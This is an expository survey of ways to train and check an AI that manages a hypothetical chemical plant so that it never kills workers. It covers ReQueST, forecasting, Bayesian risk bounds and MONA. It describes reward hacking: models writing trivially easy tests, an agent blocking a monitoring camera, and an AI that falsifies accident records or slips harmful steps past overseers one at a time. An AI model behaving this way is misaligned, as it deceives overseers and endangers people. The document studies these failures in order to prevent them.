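In a two-dimensional navigation task, the training runs started far from a trap and the tests started beside it. Agents that learned only from real training runs rarely encountered the trap, and they failed 75% of the time in the tests. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. However, the users were programs that knew the right answers, and the world model came from random exploration, which could have entered unsafe places.

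*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated this with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena that it saw in first person. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Others spent 10 hours watching short imagined clips and drawing a curve of how good each moment was, with negative values near the edge.

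Even in the best case, an ordinary agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them slips by contractors during exploration. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those slips from the data and retrained, the finished agent was about as safe as before. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to learning about an outcome never seen in training, because the world model in that version had no record of a fall and relied on the contractors' knowledge of cliffs instead. The agent gave up some performance for its safety, collecting two apples on average while the ordinary agent collected all three.

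In another version, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart and ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent mostly left the blocks alone, because people had marked touching them as bad before it could learn that pushing them apart increased its reward.

Rahtz and colleagues say the method needs someone who can explore safely and people who can recognize danger when they see it. The second condition may not hold for an AI that finds ways of tampering nobody can recognize. It also helps if danger develops gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there are few nearly unsafe moments to label.

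The plant fails the second condition more often than the first. A contractor will mark an imagined clip of a bursting valve as dangerous but see nothing wrong with a clip of a routine deferral. The danger of the deferral shows up only if the world model continues the clip until the valve bursts, so the model must already include corrosion. People's labels also don't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.2% risk. That probability would have to come from counting the bursts in thousands of simulated runs.

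### A general model of learning about catastrophes

Paul Christiano, who defined low-stakes situations, has also described a general model for the catastrophes that definition excludes. During training, the developers can ask an oracle whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, including sequences that never happened. After deployment, there is no time to ask, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. The aim is for the AI to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

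If trainers could ask unlimited questions, a simple procedure would work. Before each real episode, they would search for an imagined situation in which the AI does something catastrophic, train the AI on it, and repeat until they found no more. But a full search is impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length. Christiano suggests replacing it with an adversary, a second AI trained to find situations in which the first one fails. If a good enough adversary finds none, the first AI probably won't fail in the real world either, though he doubts that this can work alone.

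An advantage of this model is that nobody has to estimate a probability, but the oracle has to judge imagined cases correctly. A person could act as the oracle for a weak AI. For a powerful one, Christiano thinks the oracle would have to be a team of people and AIs more competent than the system being trained. The oracle must also judge decisions, not just results. In some imaginable environment, a worker dies whatever the AI does, so an oracle that looked only at deaths would find fault with every policy. But to judge whether the AI *should have known*, the oracle has to consider how likely a death looked at the time, and Plan B is a catastrophic decision only if a 1% risk is too high.

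### How good forecasters are

Designers could also ask a forecaster how likely a death is under Plan B. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI systems can now answer such questions on demand, so a calculator could use a new forecast for every plan.

The forecasts are also good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, and finds likely parity. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

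*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

These contests use questions that resolve within months, because nobody can score a forecast until the answer is known. Events further in the future are harder to forecast. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. Plan B runs for ten years, about twelve times as long as 300 days.

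A good record on ordinary questions also gives little evidence about small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster puts 0.2% on each of 100 independent events that really have a 1% chance. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and then the forecaster's record looks perfect even though every estimate was five times too low. Some companies give their bots many more questions to learn from by running them on old news with the later events removed. But those questions are all about things that have already happened or failed to happen, and none is about the end of humanity.

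The plant is an easier case because other plants have deferred inspections and some of their workers have died. A forecaster can start from those records and adjust for the valves at hand. I expect a good AI forecaster to get within a factor of a few of the right answer for Plan B. For a catastrophe with no earlier cases, the forecaster has no such records to start from.

The question about Plan B is also conditional: will someone die if the plant defers its inspections? Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

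Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because the reward should depend on what the plan would *cause*. For example, operators may inspect most often where the equipment is worst. Deaths would then be more common at plants with many inspections, and a forecaster who relied on this pattern would rate Plan A as more dangerous.

### Worst-case bounds

A cautious designer might not want a best guess at all. If the evidence fits several theories about the valves, the calculator could use the most alarming theory that remains plausible. Suppose an estimator is considering three:

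| Theory about Plan B | Weight given the evidence | Risk of a death |
|---|---|---|
| The valves outlast the deferrals | 90% | 0.02% |
| Some valves corrode unnoticed | 9.9% | 1% |
| One batch of valves is faulty | 0.1% | 20% |

The weighted average risk is about 0.14%. At that risk, Plan B scores 10.6 and beats Plan A's 9.9, even though the second theory is true. If the calculator instead uses the highest risk from any theory with a weight of at least 1%, that risk is 1% and Plan B scores 2. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05% raises the figure to 20%.

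Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derived bounds of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). In Bayesian learning, each theory starts with a weight that rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the evidence. The bounds rely on the fact that if the true theory starts with weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls below δw is at most δ. For example, its weight can fall a hundredfold only if the evidence is a hundred times more likely under the weighted average of all the theories than under the true one, and the chance of ever seeing such misleading evidence is at most 1%.

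If the estimator keeps every theory whose weight is at least δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among them. In that case, the highest risk that any of these theories assigns to a plan is an upper bound on the plan's true risk.

Such a bound suits a veto better than a reward. Before the AI acts, a separate program compares the bound with a cutoff, such as 0.1%, and blocks the plan if the bound is higher. The decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the plan falls. If the bound is exaggerated, the program may block safe plans, which costs money but kills nobody. Exaggerating the risk in a reward also changes what the AI learns to value. The safety critics described above already work partly as vetoes.

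A veto alone doesn't teach the AI anything. If the calculator rewards only earnings, the AI will keep proposing plans like Plan B while the veto is in place, and will carry them out if someone removes it. The veto also needs a safe alternative to whatever it blocks. At the plant, blocking a work order may prevent an inspection, which is the same result as Plan B.

The guarantee assumes that the list includes the true theory or one that makes the same predictions. Each theory must also define harm correctly, which is difficult because it requires saying what counts as killing. Finally, someone must compute the weights and search for the most alarming plausible theory, which nobody can do exactly for theories detailed enough to describe a real plant.

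Finally, the designers must guess w. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a million and they want 99% confidence, they have to keep every theory with a weight above one in 100 million. Some theory that unlikely will predict a disaster under almost any plan, including Plan A, so the veto will block almost everything.

Bengio's 2025 Scientist AI proposal aims to approximate such an estimator with neural networks. The system would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when the probability of harm is too high. Keeping the estimator separate from the agent removes one obvious incentive to understate the risk, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about valves.

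### Pessimism about anything new

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter used a similar idea in 2020 to design an agent that avoids disasters its designers never thought of. Their pessimistic agent keeps a set of plausible world models and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It can also hand control to a mentor, as in the asking-for-help results.

Suppose no worker has ever died at the plant while the mentor was in charge. For every model that fits the record, there is another that is almost as simple and fits equally well, but in which the reward drops to zero forever once a worker dies. Evidence from a plant without deaths cannot distinguish the two models. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore takes the second model seriously and avoids causing a death. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, such an agent will not cause an event that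 has never happened, provided the event is simple enough to describe and the agent's models include the pessimistic variants.

This approach turns the lack of examples into a reason for caution, which none of the methods that learn from failures can do. It also makes the agent cautious about everything else that is new, so it would refuse to order from a new supplier until the mentor had done so. It gives no protection against a kind of event that has already happened. If one worker died while the mentor was running the plant and the rewards continued as before, the agent would have evidence that a death doesn't affect its reward.

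The agent also needs exact calculations over an enormous set of models, so nobody can build it as described. Practical versions would approximate the set with a few neural networks trained on the same data, and those networks may all fail in the same cases.

### Estimating the AI's own chance of a disaster

The methods so far estimate what will happen if the AI carries out a plan. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about the chance that the AI will propose something disastrous. Let M(x) be the AI's output for input x, and let C be a catastrophe detector that gives 1 for a disastrous output and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from a given range of inputs.

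Developers usually search for bad inputs and train the AI on any they find. If only one input in a trillion leads to disaster, they will probably never find it. They could instead estimate the probability of disaster from the structure of the network.

Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. Nobody has ever seen this happen, but each feature is strongly active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of all 20 at once is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate depends entirely on the independence assumption. If a single cause switches on all 20 features, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

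One proposed method starts with the averages and correlations of the activity in the network's first layer, uses them to approximate those of the next layer, and continues to the output, where it estimates the probability of a catastrophe. In experiments, the proposed methods had not beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that samples more often from the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe and then corrects for the oversampling.

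A rough estimate could still be useful, because it might distinguish a harmless AI from one that behaves well only because it suspects a test. The second kind of AI will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center argues that it would have a much higher chance of disaster, because it would sometimes cause one on purpose, while a harmless AI would almost never cause one by accident.

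This doesn't help much with Plan B, because the detector would have to classify a deferred inspection as disastrous. That requires the same estimate of the valve's condition that the calculator lacks.

### Scoring an estimator when nobody dies

Any estimator must be trained, or at least checked, usually with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

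Suppose one estimator correctly puts Plan B's risk at 1% per decade and a second puts it at 0.2%. The second scores better by about 0.008 after each decade without a death, but the first scores better by about 1.6 after a death. One death outweighs about 200 decades without one, and a death occurs on average once in 100 decades, so the first estimator scores better in the long run.

The scoring rule rewards honest estimates only if the deaths are allowed to happen and someone counts them. If the training set contains no deaths, the estimator that reports 0.2% always scores better than the honest one, and an estimator that reports zero scores better than both. Training on such data therefore teaches an estimator to report that nothing is dangerous.

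### Plans that nobody carries out

A good calculator makes the probability harder to estimate. If the estimator rates Plan B as too dangerous, the plant follows Plan A, and nobody finds out what Plan B would have done. The estimator is therefore never penalized for exaggerating the risk of a rejected plan. If it understates a risk, the AI carries out the plan, and the estimate is corrected only after someone dies.

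Economists and computer scientists have studied this in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option and a decision-maker then uses the forecasts to choose one. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that experts score best by being honest, because a false forecast about a rejected option carries no penalty and can change which option is chosen.

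In an extreme case, the plant must choose between Plan A and a Plan X that earns 12 units and is certain to kill a worker. An honest expert rates Plan A's risk at 0.01%, the plant follows Plan A, and the expert's expected score is about −0.001. If the expert instead rates both plans as certain to kill, Plan A's value is −990 and Plan X's is −988, so the plant follows Plan X. A worker dies as predicted, and the expert gets a perfect score of 0. Adding the option of closing the plant would prevent this disaster, but the expert would still gain by steering the plant toward the option whose outcome is easiest to predict.

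Yiling Chen and colleagues restored the expert's incentive to be honest by having the decision-maker choose at random, with every option given some chance, and divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of following Plan B, it multiplies the score for Plan B by 1,000 when it does. On average, the expert's score is then the same as if the plant had tried every option. They also showed that honesty is no longer guaranteed if any option has no chance of being chosen.

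This is reasonable for choosing between two web page designs, but at the plant it means deliberately running a dangerous plan now and then. It is also slow, because the plant follows Plan B once in 1,000 decisions and the plan kills someone once in 100 uses, so a death would occur only about once in 100,000 decisions. If a plan might end humanity, any chance of carrying it out is unacceptable.

For physical risks, designers can partly get around this problem. When the plant rejects Plan B, it carries out the inspections, and these show which valves were corroded. The designers can then score the estimator on its predictions of corrosion, which can be checked within days. These scores don't test the step from corrosion to death, but engineers can study burst valves in a laboratory with nobody nearby. If a plan's danger comes from an AI's hidden intentions, no similar inspection is possible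 unless someone can read those intentions directly.

### How small an error is enough

Any estimate above 0.21% for Plan B is high enough for the AI to choose Plan A. If the estimator reports 0.2%, Plan B scores 12 − 0.002 × 1,000 = 10, and the AI chooses it over Plan A. If 1,000 plants switch from Plan A to Plan B in this way, the expected number of fatal accidents per decade rises from 0.1 to 10.

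| The estimator's error | Plan A's score | Plan B's score | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 2 | Plan A |
| Puts Plan B's risk at 0.2% | 9.9 | 10 | Plan B |
| Puts both risks at a fifth of their true size | 9.98 | 10 | Plan B |
| Puts both risks at ten times their true size | 9 | −88 | Plan A |

In the third row, the estimator still rates Plan B as a hundred times as dangerous as Plan A, but the AI chooses Plan B. So an estimator has to rank plans correctly by danger and also get the size of the risk right, which is the part that forecasting contests and small experiments test least.

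Exaggerating risks is safer, but it can make the AI reject a better plan. Suppose a third plan earns 12 units with a true risk of 0.05%, which makes it worth 11.5. An estimator that multiplies every risk by ten would score it at 7, so the AI would follow Plan A instead and lose 1.6 units.

A veto at 0.1% still works despite somewhat larger mistakes. It would block Plan B at an estimated risk of 0.2%, but not at the company's initial estimate of 0.02%. An AI that compares thousands of plans is also more likely to encounter such a mistake, because the highest-scoring plans tend to be those whose risk the estimator has understated.

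## Rewarding plans before they are carried out

The AI proposes a plan or a next action, the overseer judges what it would probably lead to, and the reward calculator turns that judgment into a number, called an approval reward. The overseer might be a person, a committee or another AI, and can consult a risk estimator. If the overseer can judge on day 1 that Plan B carries a 1% risk of killing a worker, the company can reward the AI for its choice of plan that day and keep that reward unchanged whatever happens later.

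The scores of 9.9 for Plan A and 2 for Plan B would then be final. Potential-based shaping later cancels the penalty for Plan B, but approval reward leaves it in place, so the 99 lucky plants in 100 no longer lead the AI to defer inspections.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed this kind of design in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers good, which are not always the moves that win. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the agent's decisions are limited by whichever is the weaker judge.

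Christiano thought this design would fail less severely than one that gives an AI a goal. A bored overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a half-hearted agent, whereas a mistake in a goal can produce an AI that works against its users and hides the problem from them. The overseer also doesn't need to define "never killing humans" completely in advance, because they can judge hard cases as they come up. An essay on the website Arbital argues that agents of this type are robust to certain errors, because they need only a vague understanding of humans to avoid some of the gravest ones.

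The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but believes that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Ratings of this kind would also lead the agent to choose Plan B, which turns out better than Plan A at 99 plants in 100. If the overseer would instead rate Plan B at −988 if a valve is going to kill someone, and at 12 if not, Plan B's expected rating is 2, and the agent chooses Plan A.

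Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* points out that rewarding steps by how good they look also lets developers use machine learning where they have no outcomes to train on, such as in long-range forecasting and policy decisions.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) formalized the idea mathematically and tested it at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training optimizes only immediate reward, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

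Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps. Myopic training drops everything after the first term, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero:

r(s, a)

An agent trained this way would have no reason to do anything that pays off later, so MONA adds an approval term:

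rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the reward for what the action achieves immediately, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose deferring one inspection saves the plant 0.1 units and raises the risk of a death by 0.05 percentage points. Twenty such deferrals would account for most of the difference between Plan A and Plan B. The immediate reward is 0.1, and an accurate overseer sets the approval at −0.0005 × 1,000 = −0.5. The total is −0.4, lower than the 0 for carrying out the inspection, so the AI learns to inspect.

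MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them enough alone. For example, the plant's AI might hand its record-keeping to a contractor who rarely files accident reports. The AI gains nothing immediately, but it receives fewer penalties for years because the register lists fewer accidents. Ordinary training credits those later gains to the decision to hire the contractor. Under MONA, the reward for that decision depends only on how the overseer rates it at the time.

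This can work even if the overseer never realizes what the contractor is for. The overseer only has to find the change a little odd and rate it slightly below keeping the records in-house.

### What the theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues draw the training setup as a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. They use an existing result that an agent has an incentive to control a variable in such a diagram if and only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts toward the decision.

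In ordinary training, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later state, with a reward at every step. All those rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from then on. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current step count. According to the theorem, the agent then has an incentive to control the current state and those two rewards, but no later state or reward.

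The approval is still on the list, so the agent has a reason to make its proposal look good. Also, the theorem is about what training encourages, which may differ from the goals a trained agent ends up with.

### Why the overseer must not wait for results

The proof fails if approval depends on what happens after the decision. Suppose the overseer waited a year and looked at the accident register before rating the decision to hire the contractor. The rating would depend on later states of the plant, and the AI would again gain from a register with few deaths. An overseer who waited the full ten years and added up all the rewards would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

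In a loan-decision task, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by having a frozen model finish each episode. Reward hacking came back, even though the agent still optimized only one step.

This rule conflicts with the proposal to reward the AI now based on a best guess and revise the reward later. If an audit finds after two years that a deferral was dangerous, a company using MONA should leave the reward for that deferral unchanged. The company can still correct the overseer, so that the next similar deferral gets a lower rating, and it can consult accident records from other plants. The AI therefore learns from the mistake only through a better-informed overseer.

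The ban on waiting for outcomes can make an exception for immediate results. In the discussion under Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, also titled *MONA*, one participant recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, which would prevent simple errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. At the plant, the overseer could check that a work order reached the right crew, but could not wait to see whether the valve held.

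### Six ways to reach a rating

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer reaches the rating | At the plant |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task without the AI | An engineer asks whether the order would help if the engineer took over tomorrow |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | The engineer assumes the AI keeps running the plant |
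| Asks a stronger predictor | A prediction market or research team forecasts the number of deaths |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The engineer runs a simulated plant for ten years |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator | The AI runs the simulated plant |
| Has the AI finish the task in reality | The company waits ten years and reads the register |

The first method limits the AI to plans the overseer could carry out, which may be too restrictive. The second method relies on people being better at judging plans than at inventing them. Farquhar and colleagues used it in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

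The researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that an overseer can be fooled by an imagined future as well as by a real one. In his example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well without realizing that it will be propaganda. The overseer then rates the paragraph highly because of an outcome they would reject if they understood it. Filan (2025) put this objection to David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in a podcast interview.

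Filan concluded that the most dangerous overseer is one with middling foresight, who sees that a step will lead to high reward but doesn't see the bad method that will produce it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to favor the step, and one who also foresees the method can reject it. Lindner thought middling foresight of this kind unlikely in a person who imagines the future step by step, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

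In the contractor scheme, suppose the company opens a market on how many deaths the register will record. Some traders realize that the contractor will leave deaths out of the register, so they bet on a low number. The overseer sees a forecast of few deaths and approves the contract. The company would do better to open a market on how many workers will die, and to settle the bets using death certificates that the AI can't influence.

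### Tests on a language model

In the test-driven development experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten test cases and then wrote a program. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code, so the model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy.

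The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 more for evaluation, with ten runs of each method. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the program.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a problem that asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later it mostly wrote programs that returned a fixed value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the evaluation problems, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

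It is not obvious why MONA's agent didn't write easy tests too. Filan pointed out that an easy test is still correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that MONA at least adds no pressure toward easy tests, and that the judge probably scored thorough tests slightly higher. The team had not tried a judge that scored correctness alone, so the result depends partly on the model's initial habits and on which tests the judge favored. At the plant, MONA would remove the incentive to hire the contractor for the sake of later rewards, but an overseer who rated both ways of keeping records equally would give the AI no reason to avoid hiring the contractor.

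The setup was also artificial. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so to leave room for improvement through training, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They suspect that this subtly affected what it learned.

Another test, in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the bad behavior that MONA was meant to prevent. The researchers expected ordinary training, but not MONA, to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models sometimes tried to cooperate under ordinary training, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA.

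### Tests in a gridworld

Camera Dropbox is a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid that allows much longer plans. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, so it can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues built the approval from the value function of an agent that plays as intended. With this approval and a planning horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Agents with longer horizons learned to block it.

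The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and a longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any cheating, but designers of a real system would not know in advance which ones. Very noisy approval was worse than none at preventing cheating, though an agent without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

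MONA also corrected an agent that already cheated. The agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA replaced this with the intended behavior.

The approval in these tests came from someone who knew the perfect solution. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (March 2026) tried a learned overseer instead. Heath reproduced the original table-based version of the game, took the results for neural-network agents from the MONA team's released data, and ran new training with learned approval. Two simple classifiers predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the probability that it would cheat, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

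| | Behaved as intended | Blocked the camera and cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The agent in the last row appears safe but mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little optimization and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or to exploit the classifiers. So there is good evidence that MONA works in this game with a perfect overseer, but almost none about how it works with a learned one, and a real plant would have to rely on an imperfect overseer.

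### What the design gives up

An AI trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies whose value its overseer can't recognize, even very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have given it a low rating.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example too pessimistic, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner thought such a program might become much better than any human. He compared it to his own work, where he often recognizes an excellent research proposal that he would not have thought of.

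A theorem in the MONA paper supports part of this. If the approval for each action equals the exact value of the resulting situation were a human expert to take over from there, then an agent that optimizes perfectly earns at least as much reward as the expert in every situation. The theorem doesn't establish how much more the agent earns, and the reward is the same one that designers may have specified badly.

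Byrnes is far less optimistic. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, he examines a version in which the AI thinks inside a sealed environment and proposes a step, which human auditors sometimes rate before anyone carries it out. He accepts that this would stop training from rewarding the AI for small, unnoticed grabs at power, but he suspects that the loss of ability could be "infinite", meaning that an AI trained this way might achieve nothing significant. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he says this loss is his main reason for ruling out MONA.

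Byrnes is again discussing brain-like AI, and says his conclusion might not apply to language models. For a brain-like AI, much depends on whether it can invent something important through steps that each make sense to a person in advance. Maintaining a chemical plant seems easier, because engineers already write plans that other engineers can check, and the owner probably doesn't need plans that, like Move 37, experts wouldn't see the value of in advance.

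MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. They argue that such tricks are easier to spot than plans spread over many steps, if each step is small enough to judge.

A proposal to defer an inspection is a single step, and the AI has a strong incentive to make it persuasive. Byrnes expects the AI's explanations for its proposals to become more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check them. He agrees that this is much less dangerous than manipulating people into helping the AI escape. But it could still kill someone at the plant if the AI learned to say that a corroded valve had recently passed a pressure test.

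Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can still notice and correct most reward hacking. They make an exception for safety properties so important that even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable, and never killing humans is clearly one of these.

### Simulating the plan in the AI's own world model

A model-based AI already predicts the consequences of its plans, so a checker might be able to use the same predictions. A reader of Byrnes's work suggested that, before the AI acts, developers run its policy forward inside its world model and discard the policy if it ends up killing far more people in the simulation than ordinary human behavior does.

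If the world model is accurate, this could work well for Plan B. Suppose the checker runs each plan 3,000 times in the model and rejects it if anyone dies. If no one dies in any run, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 0.1%. Plan B would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing. Plan A is a good plan but would pass only about 74% of the time, which the developers could fix by allowing one or two deaths across the 3,000 runs.

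More runs don't help if the world model is wrong. If it leaves out corrosion and gives Plan B a risk of 0.02%, Plan B passes about 55% of the time. An AI that proposes Plan B because it doesn't know about the corrosion will also miss the corrosion when it checks the plan. A separate world model, trained on different data, would be less likely to make the same mistake.

Someone also has to recognize a death in the simulation, and Byrnes considers this the main difficulty. He imagines a world model with 10 million unlabeled nodes and a billion connections, such as "node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209". A plan would be a list of a few thousand node numbers. The world model may predict very confidently that the plan will kill 200 million people, but nobody could tell from the list.

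The checker could read the outcome in at least three ways:

- It could look at the simulated accident register. This is easy, but the AI may have planned to falsify the register, and an accurate simulation would contain the falsified version.
- It could have a language model translate the simulation into a written account for people to read. The account might leave out the death, particularly if the AI being checked is also the translator.
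- It could use a detector for the nodes that stand for a person dying, with the same weaknesses as one trained on labeled videos of killings.

The third option is the most direct, because it checks for the death itself instead of a report of it. Byrnes doubts that any of this could keep up with a working AI. He estimates that a person consults and edits their world model about five times a second, as an AI running at human speed presumably would too. People could not inspect every plan and every edit without slowing the AI down enormously, and nobody has explained how an automatic inspector would work. The plant's AI can wait for a check, because it issues only one work order a day.

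Developers could also base the reward on the simulated outcome, but this would give up most of MONA's protection. With a perfect simulator, the AI would have much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning, including an incentive to falsify a register that the calculator reads. Farquhar and colleagues note that with an imperfect simulator, the AI at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. If developers use the simulation only to reject plans, they avoid rewarding the AI for a clean simulated record, but an AI that learns which plans pass may still adapt to the check.

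### When every step looks harmless

The overseer can judge Plan B fairly easily when the AI submits it as a whole, because all 20 deferrals appear together. If the AI submits the deferrals one at a time, each falls below a 0.1% cutoff, so the overseer may approve them all. The plant would then save 2 units but take on about 10 units of expected harm.

The errors can be much larger when the dangers interact. Suppose the chance of a dangerous leak over the decade is 10%, and the plant has three independent safeguards: inspections, a gas alarm and an automatic shut-off. Each fails to stop a leak one time in ten, and a worker dies only if all three fail. Removing a safeguard saves 1 unit.

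| Safeguards left | Risk of a death over the decade | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.01% | 0.1 units |
| Two | 0.1% | 1 unit |
| One | 1% | 10 units |
| None | 10% | 100 units |

Suppose the AI proposes removing the inspections in year 1, the alarm in year 4 and the shut-off in year 8. For simplicity, the figures cover the ten years after the last change. An overseer who compares each proposal with the original plant sees that it saves 1 unit and adds 0.9 units of expected harm, so they approve all three. Together the changes save 3 units and add 99.9 units of expected harm. An overseer who knew in year 4 that the inspections had already stopped would see that removing the alarm adds 9 units of expected harm, and would reject the proposal.

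MONA helps if the AI would otherwise have planned the whole sequence. No reward from year 8 reaches the decision in year 1, so training never teaches the AI to remove the inspections to prepare for what comes later. But if every step gets a good rating by itself, the AI will learn to take every step even without planning the sequence. Farquhar and colleagues concede in their post that each step towards a disastrous multi-step hack might also be the one that seems best to people at the time.

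The company could require the AI to submit all ten years as a single proposal, which would show the three removals together. However, MONA gives no protection within a step, and a ten-year step gives the AI many more ways to make a bad plan look good. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage by itself.

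It would be better to keep the steps small and have the overseer rate each one by the plant's total risk after it, including everything the AI has already changed. In ordinary training this would make the AI far too cautious, but with MONA the AI considers only one step at a time. The risk it starts from is the same whichever action it takes, so penalizing the total leads to the same choice as penalizing the increase. The overseer needs an up-to-date record, kept by someone other than the AI, of which safeguards still work.

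## Rewarding thoughts

If an overseer rates only the AI's proposals, the calculator can't score anything the AI considers but never proposes. Byrnes suggested in 2020 that an AI would be easier to steer if reward could respond to what it imagines and foresees, and not just to what it does. People can foresee that an addictive drug would change what they want, and avoid it, because merely thinking about the drug doesn't cause that change.

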